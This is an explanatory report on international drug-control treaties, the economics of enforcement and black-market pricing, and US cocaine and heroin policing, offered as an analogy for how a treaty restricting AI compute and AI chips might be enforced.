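# Drug-control treaties, national enforcement and the prospect of a black market in AI compute

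## How treaty bans rely on national police, and what a ban does to prices

International treaties restrict several kinds of goods that private people make and trade for profit, and narcotic drugs are the oldest large case. These treaties bind governments, and their restrictions apply to poppy farmers, chemists and freight agents only once a government outlaws what they do and pays police, customs officers and inspectors to enforce the law. Drug control has worked this way for more than a century. People who want an international limit on advanced AI have proposed treaties that would restrict computing power in much the same way.

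A state can sign such a treaty in good faith and still fail to enforce it at home, because breaking the ban is profitable. UN inspectors who examined Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in the early 1990s found that it had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had as much will and ability to control such exports as any country. How well national enforcement works against people who profit from breaking a ban, and whether AI chips would be easier or harder to control than drugs, depends partly on who enforces the ban and partly on how it affects prices.

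### Who enforces a treaty

Some treaties need no police. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and since only states test nuclear weapons, a government complies by not testing. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions requires more, because the sulphur comes from power stations and cars that the government mostly does not run.

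Drug treaties also have to change what private people do, and they rest on a principle called *indirect control*, under which national governments deal with the people who grow, make, sell or use drugs, while international bodies only supervise the governments. Boister's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* traces the principle from the League of Nations treaties to the Single Convention of 1961, which consolidated them, and notes that proposals for more direct international control inevitably met opposition. Hathaway's *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (2007) argues that a treaty's effect on a state depends largely on domestic enforcement and on the treaty's collateral consequences. Domestic enforcement probably matters at least as much for drugs or chips, because the offender is someone with money at stake rather than the government itself, the usual offender in human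 rights cases.

A *black market* is trade that breaks a ban or a licensing rule. Its goods can be made secretly, as heroin is, or come from *diversion*, the movement of lawfully made goods out of licensed channels to a forbidden buyer or use. The *detection rate* is the share of illegal activity that authorities or investigators discover. Nobody can observe it directly, because the total includes undiscovered activity.

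Even when enforcement disrupts the drug trade, the trade may move instead of shrinking. This *displacement* can be to another place, route, product or method. A drug maker who loses access to one *precursor*, a chemical from which a drug is made, may switch to another. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, observe that campaigns in source countries sometimes cut production in one country, but that other lawless regions seem to have no shortage of poor farmers and criminals to make up the lost production.

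People use "ban" loosely to mean either a total ban, which makes a good illegal for everyone, or a licensing system, which lets only approved people make, hold or trade it. Most of the Single Convention is a licensing system. It limits drugs to medical and scientific purposes and, as Boister explains, reserves prohibition for substances on its strictest list, with an exception for small research quantities. American export rules for AI chips also work by licence. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes a January 2026 rule that permits exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case.

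Under a total ban, possession is itself evidence of an offence, but under licensing an inspector has to show where a unit came from or where its owner meant to send it, because illegal units look exactly like legal ones. Licensing also gives the black market a cheap source of supply, since licensed factories can work openly and at full scale. In exchange, the authorities can deal with firms that, unlike clandestine laboratories, have addresses, accounts and licences that can be revoked.

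### What a limit on AI compute would count

*AI compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised *AI chips*. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), so a forbidden user could in principle rent compute without acquiring any chips.

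AI chips differ greatly in power, so an inspector who only counts them learns little about their total computing capacity. The common unit is the *H100-equivalent*, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to this unit by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ.

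Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the capacity sold per quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, and that 72 per cent of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Under indirect control, a handful of national agencies would therefore do most of the enforcement.

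An H100-equivalent measures how fast hardware can work. The amount of computing a job took is measured in *FLOP*, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, which produced the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If an H100 does 10^15 useful operations a second, which is optimistic but of the right order of magnitude, 100,000 of them would finish that run in about 58 days. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computing above which a rule forbids an activity or requires a licence or monitoring. Lawmakers can set it in FLOP for a training run, or in H100-equivalents for the hardware that somebody keeps in one place. An inspector can visit the building where hardware is kept, but has to reconstruct a training run from records once it has ended.

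### Why sellers charge for risk

The standard economic account of enforcement in an illegal market comes from Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman's *Risks and Prices* (1986). Seizures cost drug dealers money, and dealers pass that cost on to their customers. Reuter and Kleiman apply the same reasoning to the risks of arrest, prison, and injury by other criminals. Dealers charge more for taking these risks, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than construction workers who do comparable work on safer sites. The part of the price that compensates dealers for seizure, arrest and punishment is called the *risk premium*.

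*Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction* (Caulkins and MacCoun, 2003) sets out the premises behind the argument that greater risk to dealers raises drug prices. The first is that people sell drugs mainly for money. The second is that entry is easy, because the work takes few specialised skills and little capital, and no single supplier gains enough from keeping newcomers out to make it worthwhile. People therefore keep entering until dealing, after accounting for its risks, pays no better than their alternatives. The third is that ordinary production costs are too small to drive the price. If these premises hold, a rise in risk must raise the price, because some dealers would be better off elsewhere at the old price, and when they leave, the remaining supply sells for more.

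Cocaine fits the premise about production costs well. Caulkins and Reuter point out that a courier firm would carry a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50. A kilogram of cocaine sold for less than $1,500 at export and around $15,000 once landed. Smuggling was competitive, so the gap was not monopoly profit. In their breakdown of cocaine's cost in 1990, the wholesale price in Colombia made up 1 per cent of the total, seizures of drugs and assets 8 to 11 per cent, compensation for the risk of prison 24 per cent, and compensation for physical danger 33 per cent. That last figure comes from Washington, DC, in the late 1980s, when the market was near its most violent, and may well be too high for other times and places.

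Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a ban raises prices, since legal goods also cost far more in a shop than on a farm. *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* compares the ratio of retail to farm prices for cocaine and heroin with the ratio for several legal goods. It estimates that both drugs cost substantially more than they would in a legal market, but that the difference is smaller than earlier research had suggested. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, found little evidence that increasing enforcement raises prices further.

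### The break-even price

The argument fits into a line of algebra. A seller spends c to bring one unit of a good to market. With probability p the police catch the seller, take the unit and impose a penalty worth F in money. With probability 1 − p the unit reaches a buyer, who pays P. The seller breaks even on average when expected revenue equals expected cost:

(1 − p)P = c + pF

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the price:

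P = (c + pF) / (1 − p)

Free entry keeps the market at this price, because new sellers enter when the price is higher and existing sellers quit when it is lower. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) uses the same formula but adds to c the amount A that sellers spend per unit on avoiding capture.

Suppose the good costs 100 to supply, police catch one shipment in five, and the penalty costs the seller the equivalent of 200. Then the price is P = (100 + 0.2 × 200) / 0.8 = 175. Of the extra 75, 25 covers lost goods, because a seller who loses one unit in five has to ship 1.25 units for each one sold, and the other 50 covers the penalty. Caulkins and Reuter give a similar example in which police seize a third of all drugs every year, so traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and users pay for all 1.5.

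The cost of avoiding capture can raise the price considerably further. If sellers in the example also had to spend 20 a unit on slower routes and hiding places to keep their chance of capture at one in five, the price would be 200.

At the break-even price of 175, sellers make nothing on average, but one who gets through makes 75 and one who is caught loses 300. If the penalty doubles to 400, the price rises to 225 and a seller who gets through makes 125. Becker and colleagues conclude more generally that harsher punishment leaves expected profits at zero but makes the people who escape it richer. Doubling the chance of capture has a larger effect in this example. With p = 0.4 and the penalty back at 200, the price rises to 300, because sellers lose twice as many goods and also face the penalty twice as often.

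What a higher price does to sales depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. Economists call demand inelastic when the figure lies between 0 and −1, and elastic when it lies beyond −1. With a constant elasticity ε, the new quantity is the old one multiplied by (new price / old price)^ε. The price ratio here is 1.75. Starting from legal sales of 1,000 units:

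| | Legal market | Ban, elasticity −0.5 | Ban, elasticity −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 175 | 175 |
| Units sold | 1,000 | 756 (down 24%) | 432 (down 57%) |
| Sellers' revenue | 100,000 | 132,300 (up 32%) | 75,600 (down 24%) |

Police effort and price are the same in both cases, but when demand is inelastic, the black market takes in a third more money than the legal trade did. This is why Caulkins and Reuter call elasticity perhaps the most important parameter in judging supply control. Overdoses and dependence rise and fall with consumption, but corruption, thefts by users who need money, and fights between dealers rise and fall with spending, so they can get worse while consumption falls.

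Becker and colleagues say that no reliable estimates exist of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs, because data on prices and quantities are so scarce. The available estimates cluster around −0.5, though a few studies find an elasticity much larger in absolute value. The theory of addiction that Becker and colleagues favour implies that demand responds more to price in the long run than in the short run.

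### What enforcement costs society

In a competitive trade with no profit left over, everything buyers spend goes into supplying the good. Becker and colleagues count seized cargo, evasion and punishment as part of that supply cost. So when demand is inelastic, every increase in enforcement cuts consumption but increases the resources the trade uses up.

They use this to test whether enforcement is worthwhile, by comparing the marginal social value of the good, V, with marginal revenue, P(1 + 1/ε). V is what one more unit is worth to its user, minus the harm it does to everyone else. Marginal revenue in this model equals the change in the trade's total cost when it sells one more unit. Even if policing costs the state nothing, cutting sales below the free-market level makes society better off only if V is lower than marginal revenue.

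In the worked example, the legal price is 100. With an elasticity of −0.5, marginal revenue is 100 × (1 − 2) = −100. Suppressing the last unit deprives its user of something worth 100 and adds another 100 to the trade's costs, so it is worthwhile only if that unit does more than 200 of harm to other people. With an elasticity of −1.5, marginal revenue is about 33 and the threshold falls to about 67. If the harm is below the threshold, the best policy in the model is to leave the market alone, even though the good does damage.

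The state's enforcement costs tend to follow the same pattern. Becker and colleagues divide these costs into a fixed part, a part that grows with the size of the trade, and a part that grows with the number of people the state punishes. When demand is elastic, extra enforcement shrinks the trade quickly and the variable costs fall with it, so the state can even save money. When demand is inelastic, the trade stays large and total costs rise.

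None of this shows that bans are a mistake in general. The test depends on V, and people who propose limits on AI compute tend to think some uses could do catastrophic harm. If they are right, V is so far below zero for those uses that enforcement passes the test at any plausible elasticity. The elasticity then determines how expensive the ban will be and how much money its opponents will have.

### The comparison with a tax

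If the aim is only to make a good scarcer, a tax on legal sales does better than a ban in this model. Suppose the police can still make underground supply cost 175 a unit, and the state legalises the good and taxes it at slightly less than 75. Legal firms can then sell at just below 175, so smugglers have to sell legally or quit. Buyers still take about 756 units, but the treasury now collects close to 57,000 that would have gone into lost cargo and punishment. Enforcement only has to keep underground selling unattractive, so the state pays little more than its fixed enforcement costs. Becker and colleagues conclude that the best tax could reduce drug use by more than the best-run war on drugs.

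The result depends on several assumptions. Suppliers compete, and in the basic version they all have the same constant unit cost. The government seeks the general welfare and can choose whatever punishments it needs for tax evaders. Demand must not fall much merely because a good becomes illegal, though the three economists admit that the evidence on this is unclear. They also treat punishment as a pure loss. Fines would instead transfer money to the state, but some illegal suppliers cannot pay a large fine, so prison is the remaining punishment for them.

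On the other side, Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer had already suggested in 2001 that a strict limit on quantity may be easier to enforce than a tax, because finding the good is likely to be evidence of a crime, while proving that nobody paid the tax on it is harder. Becker and colleagues answer that somebody still has to find the good, and that finding drugs and punishing offenders takes considerable public resources. Both sides have a point, and which policy is easier to enforce probably depends on how hard the good is to hide.

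A tax also suits harms that grow with each additional unit. If a treaty exists to prevent even one training run above a threshold, a government cannot sensibly sell permission to exceed it. For such a rule, the tax comparison is useful mainly as a reminder that when licensing gives buyers a lawful route that is open and cheap enough, most take it, and the police have fewer people to chase.

### What the formula leaves out

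The chance of capture, p, depends on how much enforcement there is per unit sold. Caulkins and Reuter describe Kleiman's idea of "enforcement swamping", in which a market grows faster than enforcement and each seller's risk falls. If the market grows tenfold while enforcement grows only fivefold, that risk halves. In the worked example, halving p from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the price from 175 to 133, and the lower price helps the market grow further.

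Sellers can also bribe officials to lower p, the risk of capture. If one seller halves that risk to 0.1 while rivals still face the full risk and the market price stays at 175, that seller's expected profit before the bribe is 0.9 × 175 − 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 37.5 a unit, which is the most the seller would pay for protection. A higher penalty raises this maximum. Becker and colleagues discuss corruption and violence only in words, with no term for either in their equations. They write that suppliers who avoid detection make huge profits, which give them the means to corrupt officials and a motive to kill police officers and competitors.

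Violence also affects prices. Illegal traders cannot take a broken contract to court, so people who can enforce agreements by threat have an advantage. Their presence makes the trade more dangerous, and dealers charge more for that danger, separately from the risk of arrest. Arrests usually raise prices, but Caulkins and Reuter cite a theoretical model in which removing the most violent dealers lowers them by making the trade safer for the rest.

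The formula also assumes that sellers price their risks correctly. A legal firm that undercharges runs out of cash, but a drug business can undercharge for the risk of prison without running out, because that risk is not a cash expense. Caulkins and MacCoun argue that such a business can carry on indefinitely with dealers who are never fully compensated for the dangers they run, and that this may partly explain why prices respond so weakly to policing. They present this as a plausible explanation and do not claim to have measured it.

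Free entry is a weaker assumption if the work requires scarce skills. When almost anyone can do the work, someone soon replaces a person who is arrested, so the arrest changes the price only through the risk it signals to others. When a trade depends on expensive equipment or a few people with rare knowledge, arresting those people reduces supply directly, and the remaining suppliers can charge more than the break-even price. But the skills that matter under a ban may not be technical. Becker and colleagues note that under American alcohol prohibition, most legal producers left the industry, and people better at supplying secret retailers and evading or bribing the police took their place.

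The result changes most when supply is fixed. The formula treats c as constant, which assumes that sellers can always obtain another unit at the same cost. If the quantity is fixed, buyers bid the price up to the level that clears the market. A penalty then reduces the seller's margin, and it doesn't change the price or the amount sold until the margin is gone. Becker and colleagues show that a given amount of enforcement achieves less when supply is less responsive to price. Starting from a free market, enforcement makes society worse off if neither elasticity exceeds 2 in absolute value and the harm a unit does to other people is no greater than its price.

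AI chips may be close to this case in the short run, because a shortage of one component can limit production across the industry. IFP worked through an example in which the supply of one type of high-bandwidth memory cannot grow. Every 100,000 H200 chips that Nvidia makes for China would then delay about 75,000 of its newer B200 chips, which use the same memory. When supply is that tight, a smuggler who wants more chips cannot have more produced, as a cocaine trafficker can with cocaine, and has to outbid a lawful buyer for existing ones.

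## The Single Convention: what it requires of states and how it is enforced

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs leaves governments to police the drug trade. Its drafters considered giving an international body the power to punish governments that neglected this duty, but the conference that adopted the treaty in 1961 refused. The resulting system tracks lawful drugs in great detail but relies mostly on persuasion when a government fails to police the illegal trade.

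### What the 1961 conference left out

Work on the treaty began in 1948, after the United States asked the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a policy-making body of governments, for a single agreement to replace the older ones. Boister describes three drafts, written between 1950 and 1958. The first proposed an international body that could revise a country's declared drug needs without its consent, and a clearing house that would approve exports. Governments rejected the international body as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and the clearing house mainly because it would have slowed deliveries.

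The third draft, which went to a conference of 73 states in New York in January 1961, was still strict. Under it, an international board could order an embargo on drug trade with a state that broke the treaty, and could make inquiries on that state's territory. Only seven named countries could export opium. All three provisions came from a 1953 opium protocol that the main producing countries had declined to support.

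Opium growers, led by India, Turkey, Pakistan and Burma, wanted loose rules for crops and tight ones for synthetic drugs. The industrial countries that made synthetic drugs, including Britain, Switzerland, West Germany and Japan, fought restrictions on manufacturing. They also opposed strict limits on cultivation, because they feared growers would then stay out of the treaty. The Soviet bloc objected to any powerful international supervisor. The United States, France, Sweden, Brazil and the Taiwan authority, which then represented China, had no direct economic interest in the trade and defended the strict draft.

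Producing states and the Soviet bloc opposed the binding embargo. IDPC and GDPO's *The Spectre of Article 14* (2023), an analysis by a network of drug-policy organisations and a research group at Swansea University, reports that delegates feared a board with "powers of a super-government". The Soviet Union was especially vocal, and the local inquiries were dropped because of the same worry about sovereignty. The Soviet bloc also led the opposition to the closed list of exporters, which treated states unequally. The compromise allowed countries that had exported opium in the previous decade to continue, but required newcomers producing five tons or more to get the consent of the UN's Economic and Social Council.

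Canada's delegate warned that unrealistic police measures would keep many countries from signing, and he was probably right. But the strict group lost so much that the United States, which had started the project, cast the only vote against the Council's 1962 resolution supporting the treaty's adoption.

### One shipment of morphine

Article 4 requires states to limit drugs to medical and scientific purposes at every stage, from production to possession and use. Most of the other articles are meant to separate lawful trade from everything else, and nearly all of them apply to a shipment of morphine.

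The *estimates system* sets yearly ceilings on each country's lawful manufacture and import of narcotic drugs. Governments forecast their needs and send the forecasts to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of independent experts that the treaty created. INCB must confirm the figures, and under article 12 it can set them for a government that sends none. According to INCB's *Report of the International Narcotics Control Board for 2024* (2025), 167 countries and territories (78 per cent of those asked) had sent estimates for 2025 by November 2024. Another 33 countries were operating in 2024 on estimates that INCB had set for them.

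Article 21 turns the estimates into a limit. For each drug, in each year:

manufacture + imports ≤ medical and scientific consumption + use in making other products + exports + additions to stock + special purposes

The estimates cap most of the items on the right, so a government cannot justify a large import by saying afterwards that it wanted a bigger stock.

Suppose a country with no drug industry expects its hospitals to use 200 kg of morphine next year and wants to add 20 kg to its reserve. Once INCB confirms these figures, the country can import 220 kg. The morphine begins as opium grown on a licensed farm in another country. Article 23 requires any state that permits opium farming to run a national opium agency, which chooses the growing areas and licenses the growers. Farmers must hand over their entire crop to the agency, so no private dealer can lawfully buy from them. Only the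 agency may hold stocks of opium or trade it wholesale and across borders.

The agency sells the opium to a licensed manufacturer in a third country, which extracts the morphine. When an importer in the hospital country orders 50 kg of morphine, that country's government issues an import authorisation. The manufacturer's government must verify that this document is genuine and, under article 31, that the quantity fits within the hospital country's estimates. It may issue the export authorisation for the morphine only after both checks. The opium shipment to the manufacturer also required an import and an export authorisation. After the morphine arrives, only licensed firms may distribute it, and they must keep records. Patients need a prescription to obtain it.

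INCB then checks the trade by comparing the annual reports that Article 20 requires from both governments. If the exporter reports 50 kg and the importer reports 40 kg, the governments have to account for the difference. INCB opened inquiries with 32 countries about such discrepancies in the 2023 narcotics trade. By November 2024 it had received 21 replies, and most of the explanations were routine, such as clerical errors or a transit country listed as the buyer.

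The annual reports can also reveal a breach that does not show up in the paperwork for single shipments. If officials in the hospital country lose track of their own authorisations, two exporters might each send 150 kg. Each shipment is below the 220 kg ceiling, but together they exceed it by 80 kg. INCB contacted 18 countries about possible excess imports or exports in 2023, and six had answered by November 2024.

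These controls track a drug as it passes from one government's supervision to another's. If a pharmacist in the importing country sells morphine illegally, the international figures can still balance, and only that country's inspectors can detect the sale.

### Criminal law and article 14

Articles 35 and 36 deal with people outside the licensed trade. They require governments to cooperate against trafficking and to make it a crime to grow, make, possess, sell or move drugs contrary to the treaty. Punishment must match the seriousness of the offence. Both duties are subject to each country's constitution and domestic law. The treaty sets no minimum sentence or minimum number of inspectors, so a government can formally meet much of article 36 with a law that it rarely enforces.

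The drafters also deliberately left drug *use* out of the list of offences. Bewley-Taylor, following Boister's legal analysis, concludes in *Politics and Finite Flexibilities* that the 1961 text does not require states to criminalise possession for personal use.

If a government's failure to carry out the Single Convention is bad enough to endanger the treaty's aims, INCB can use article 14, the treaty's only sanctions procedure. The procedure now has four steps.

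| Step | What INCB may do | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose confidential consultations or ask for an explanation | Decline to consult, though it owes an explanation |
| 2 | Call for remedial measures | Refuse, and risk escalation |
| 3 | Propose a study of the problem on the country's territory | Turn the study down, or reject the experts INCB offers |
| 4 | Take the matter to the other parties and UN bodies, and recommend an embargo on drug trade with the country | Put its own view in the report and appeal to the Economic and Social Council |

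INCB needs a two-thirds majority of its members for each decision, and other states remain free to ignore a recommended embargo.

The embargo also has a drawback, because it would stop lawful trade, mostly in medicines. Adolf Lande, a UN official who helped to draft the convention, pointed out that cutting off a country's imports could deprive sick people of drugs, while industrial countries, which made their own, would be unaffected. The older treaties allowed only embargoes on imports. The 1961 convention added embargoes on exports, which Lande thought a more suitable penalty because they would hurt the offender's economic interests.

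### What the later treaties added

In 1972, during President Nixon's "war on drugs", the United States tried again to make the embargo binding. Several delegations objected that only the UN Security Council could impose sanctions on a government, and the proposal failed. The Protocol adopted that year enlarged INCB from 11 members to 13 and added the study in step 3. It also let INCB act when a country had become an important centre of illegal production or traffic without breaking the treaty. Under a new article 14 bis, INCB could ask UN agencies to send such a country money or technical help. The Protocol also strengthened extradition and allowed states to offer drug users treatment instead of punishment.

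The 1988 Convention against illicit traffic dealt more directly with criminals. INCB (2026) lists its main additions as rules against money laundering and the diversion of precursor chemicals, and detailed provisions on cooperation between countries in criminal cases. The Convention also left states less discretion over personal use. Article 3(2) requires each state to criminalise possession, purchase and cultivation for personal consumption, but again subject to the state's constitutional principles and the basic concepts of its legal system. Bewley-Taylor calls this a clear escape clause, since a state whose courts strike down such a law does not breach the treaty.

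### The record on lawful trade

INCB describes diversion from the licensed international trade as very low. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) reports INCB's view that diversion of lawfully made psychotropic substances has virtually stopped. These substances, which include sedatives and stimulants, come under a separate convention of 1971.

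INCB is praising a system that it runs, and it can count only detected diversion. But the history of the 1971 convention provides some independent support for its view. That treaty did not require import and export authorisations for substances in its two less strict schedules, and traffickers widely diverted them from international trade in the 1970s and 1980s. Economic and Social Council resolutions in 1985, 1987 and 1993 then asked governments to require authorisations for these substances too. All major trading countries now do so, and INCB knows of only one case of diversion of psychotropic substances from international trade in recent years.

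The paperwork seems to have worked, but the low figure probably also reflects changes in clandestine laboratories. These became better and cheaper over the same decades, and a trafficker who can make a drug has less reason to forge a certificate.

Governments do not keep closely to the ceilings, even though diversion is low. In 2023 INCB found 310 cases, across 101 countries and territories, in which imports of a psychotropic substance exceeded the country's own stated needs. Those limits are voluntary, and 64 governments had not fully revised theirs for at least three years, so many of the excesses may only reflect outdated forecasts.

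The reporting behind the mandatory limits has gaps as well. CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026), informal notes on the Commission's March 2026 session, records an American complaint that fewer than half of member states had sent their estimates on time and a quarter had sent none. INCB also depends on UN funding, and it made no country missions in 2024 because the UN was short of cash.

The system has done worse at its other purpose, supplying medicine. At the same session the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) stated that 7 per cent of the world's population consumes 90 per cent of its morphine and equivalent painkillers. INCB finds no shortage of raw material. It suspects that some governments submit estimates below their medical needs, and these estimates become legal limits on imports. Poverty and a lack of affordable products also contribute, so better estimates alone wouldn't fix the problem.

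### The record on article 14

Because the early steps are confidential, nobody outside INCB knows exactly how often it has used article 14. IDPC and GDPO cite a 2012 estimate that INCB had threatened action against countries about five times since the convention took effect, and that governments had apparently backed down before it went further. Herbert Schaepe, INCB's secretary from 1991 to 2004, said one country backed down because it did not want to be named before the Economic and Social Council as a treaty breaker. By the beginning of 2023, INCB had never recommended an embargo.

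Afghanistan is the only country whose case has become public. INCB invoked article 14 against it in May 2000, according to UNAMA, the UN mission there. The procedure was still open five years later, and UN Information Service (2005) reported that Afghanistan was by far the world's largest producer of opium poppy. In May 2018, with the Afghan government's consent, INCB turned to article 14 bis, which UN Information Service describes as a route to technical and financial help. Shaming could do little because the government did not control much of the land where poppy grew. The large fall in cultivation came later, from the Taliban's own ban, which Amu TV (2026) credits with a 95 per cent drop between 2022 and 2025.

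The threat of exposure seems to have worked on governments that cared about their reputation and could change their conduct. The evidence for even that is thin, because there are so few cases and the files are not public.

### Illegal supply and punishment today

Outside Afghanistan, the illegal trade is mostly growing. INCB describes South America's cocaine market as the fastest-growing illicit drug market, with rising production feeding new demand in Africa and Asia. Methamphetamine seizures in East and South-East Asia have reached a record, although seizures also rise when police work harder. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) reports 755 new psychoactive substances on the world market in 2024, including 118 that had never appeared before. Only one in 12 people with drug use disorders receives treatment.

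Governments have passed the criminal laws that the treaties call for, and they enforce them. UNODC estimates that in 2024 about 5.9 million people were in formal contact with the criminal justice system for drug offences. About 3.7 million people were prosecuted and 2.2 million were convicted, or roughly six convictions for every ten prosecutions, though a case that opens in one year may end in another.

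About two thirds of the 5.9 million people, or nearly four million, were there for drug use or possession. The 1961 treaty was aimed mainly at traffickers and gave governments considerable room to leave users alone, yet most of this enforcement falls on users. Users are much easier to find than wholesalers, which may explain part of the imbalance.

### Governments that stopped enforcing the cannabis rules

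Some governments that are able to enforce the treaty have decided not to do so for cannabis. Some American states and Uruguay began to legalise recreational use in 2012 and 2013, and Canada followed in 2018. IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026) lists Germany, Malta, Luxembourg, South Africa, Czechia and 28 US states among the places that now have some model of regulation, and puts the population affected at more than 380 million.

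INCB and many of its opponents agree that the Single Convention prohibits a legal recreational cannabis market. Jelsma, Bewley-Taylor and colleagues support legalisation, but conclude in *A House of Cards* that such a market breaches article 4. They point to article 49, which gave countries with traditional cannabis use a temporary exemption of up to 25 years. India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal used the exemption, which ran out in 1989. It would have made little sense if the treaty already allowed recreational use. They also reject the argument that recreational cannabis falls under the treaty's exception for drugs used in industry, because the drafters meant it for uses such as morphine in photography, where nobody consumes the drug.

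The governments concerned have defended themselves in different ways. The United States pointed out that cannabis remained illegal under federal law, although INCB holds that the treaty binds a federal country throughout its territory. Uruguay argued that its human rights obligations take priority. Canada, whose delegate had told the 1961 conference that it had no reason to fear article 14, admitted that it would contravene the conventions and offered to work with other parties on a solution.

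The consequences so far have been diplomatic. In 2018 INCB accused Canada of violating fundamental provisions of the treaty, and Russia, with support from Japan and China, urged INCB to use article 14. In September 2022 INCB's president reminded governments of that power without naming anyone. IDPC and GDPO think some governments had probably already received letters, but they cannot imagine an elected government reversing a popular reform because INCB objects. An embargo on medical drugs would be a strange response to a domestic cannabis market, and it would harm patients.

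The list of countries that allow non-medical cannabis has kept growing. In March 2026 the Netherlands told the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs that coffee shops in ten municipalities could now sell only cannabis from designated suppliers. The rule is part of an experiment that the Dutch Council of State had judged to be presumably in breach of international law. At the same session, Russia complained that more and more countries were openly violating the conventions.

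The dispute has damaged cooperation on other drugs. For decades the Commission adopted its resolutions by consensus. In 2024 it put two to a vote for the first time, and in 2025 members demanded votes on all of them. INCB attributes the change partly to disagreements, notably about cannabis, over how states carry out their obligations.

States can lawfully free themselves from treaty rules they object to. Bolivia left the Single Convention over its ban on the coca leaf and rejoined in 2013 with a reservation. Bewley-Taylor prefers an agreement in which like-minded states change the cannabis rules only among themselves, which the general law of treaties permits under certain conditions. Openly breaching the convention has had so few consequences that most governments have used neither option.

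### How defenders and critics read the record

INCB's president, Sevil Atasoy, argues that the conventions have effectively balanced action against trafficking with access to medicines for 60 years. The best evidence for this view is the licensed trade, where INCB's estimates covered more than 1,500 tons of narcotic drugs in 2024 and very little seems to have leaked across borders. Defenders can add that the treaty system now helps against chemicals too, since governments used an INCB notification system in March 2025 to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor. On this view, governments are to blame for the failures because they report late, legalise cannabis or lack the means to police their own territory.

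Reformers answer that a system should not get credit for the part of the market that was easiest to control. IDPC complains that the *World Drug Report* documents growing harm each year without seriously examining alternatives such as decriminalisation, which 69 jurisdictions in 39 countries have adopted in some form. Transform, a British group that campaigns for legal regulation, argues in *UN World Drug Report problems but no solutions* that UNODC now quietly accepts that prohibition is a cause of violence and instability.

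Other critics want stronger treaties. Brookings' *Synthetic drug threats require a new international treaty* argues mainly that the current process is too slow, because the Commission meets once a year to add drugs to the controlled lists and usually considers them one at a time. In March 2026 it added three. Many of the 118 substances that first appeared in 2024 may never sell widely, but the few that do can spread for a year or longer before states have any international duty to control them. The paper's proposal would let INCB trigger temporary national controls within perhaps 30 days and would cover whole families of precursor chemicals. It would also give INCB more authority over governments, which the 1961 and 1972 conferences both resisted.

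Whether defenders or reformers are right depends largely on how many people would use drugs without the treaties. Almost every country has joined them, so there is no good comparison group. Places that have legalised cannabis are beginning to provide one, and Scoop's *Legalizing Cannabis Fails To Address Health Risks* reports INCB's claim in 2023 that cannabis-related health problems had risen in every jurisdiction that legalised. A rise after legalisation is weak evidence by itself, because researchers would also need to know whether health problems were already increasing, what happened in similar places that kept the ban, and whether patients had become more willing to tell doctors about cannabis use once it was legal.

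## Cocaine and heroin in the United States: what heavier policing did to prices

The United States offers a test of heavier policing, though not of the drug treaties themselves, since there is no world without them to compare. Cocaine and heroin have been illegal there throughout the period since 1980, while the punishment for selling them rose several times over. By the late 2000s American governments were spending roughly $40 billion a year on drug control, by Caulkins and Reuter's estimate, and about three quarters of that went to enforcement. If heavier policing shrinks a lucrative market by making sellers charge more for their risks, both drugs should have become more expensive, but their prices fell.

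### Prisoners, risk and prices

The prisoner counts below come from *Trends in U.S. Corrections* (2018), a fact sheet by The Sentencing Project, which campaigns for less imprisonment. The cocaine figures come from Caulkins and Reuter, and the heroin prices from *Street Drug Prices Hit 20 Year Low*, a news summary of a report by the White House drug policy office.

| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
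| People in prison or jail for drug offences | 40,900 (1980) | 469,545 (2015) | about 11 times as many |
| A cocaine seller's risk of prison (1985 = 1) | 1 | more than 5 (2005) | more than fivefold |
| Retail price of pure cocaine (1985 = 100) | 100 | 25 (2005) | down 75% |
| Price of a gram of heroin | $329 (1981) | $60 (early 2003) | down 82% |

The prisoner count lumps all drugs together and includes people in local jails who are awaiting trial. Marijuana accounted for only about 27,000 state prisoners in 1997, so it inflates the count less than one might expect. Many of the people convicted of possession were sellers. Of the roughly 90,000 people in state prison for possession in 1997, only about a third told a survey that they had held fewer than ten retail units. A single-day count also rises when sentences get longer. *Mass Incarceration Trends* (Pearce, 2026) reports that people who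 left federal prison in 1986 after a drug conviction had served an average of less than two years, compared with seven years by 2005.

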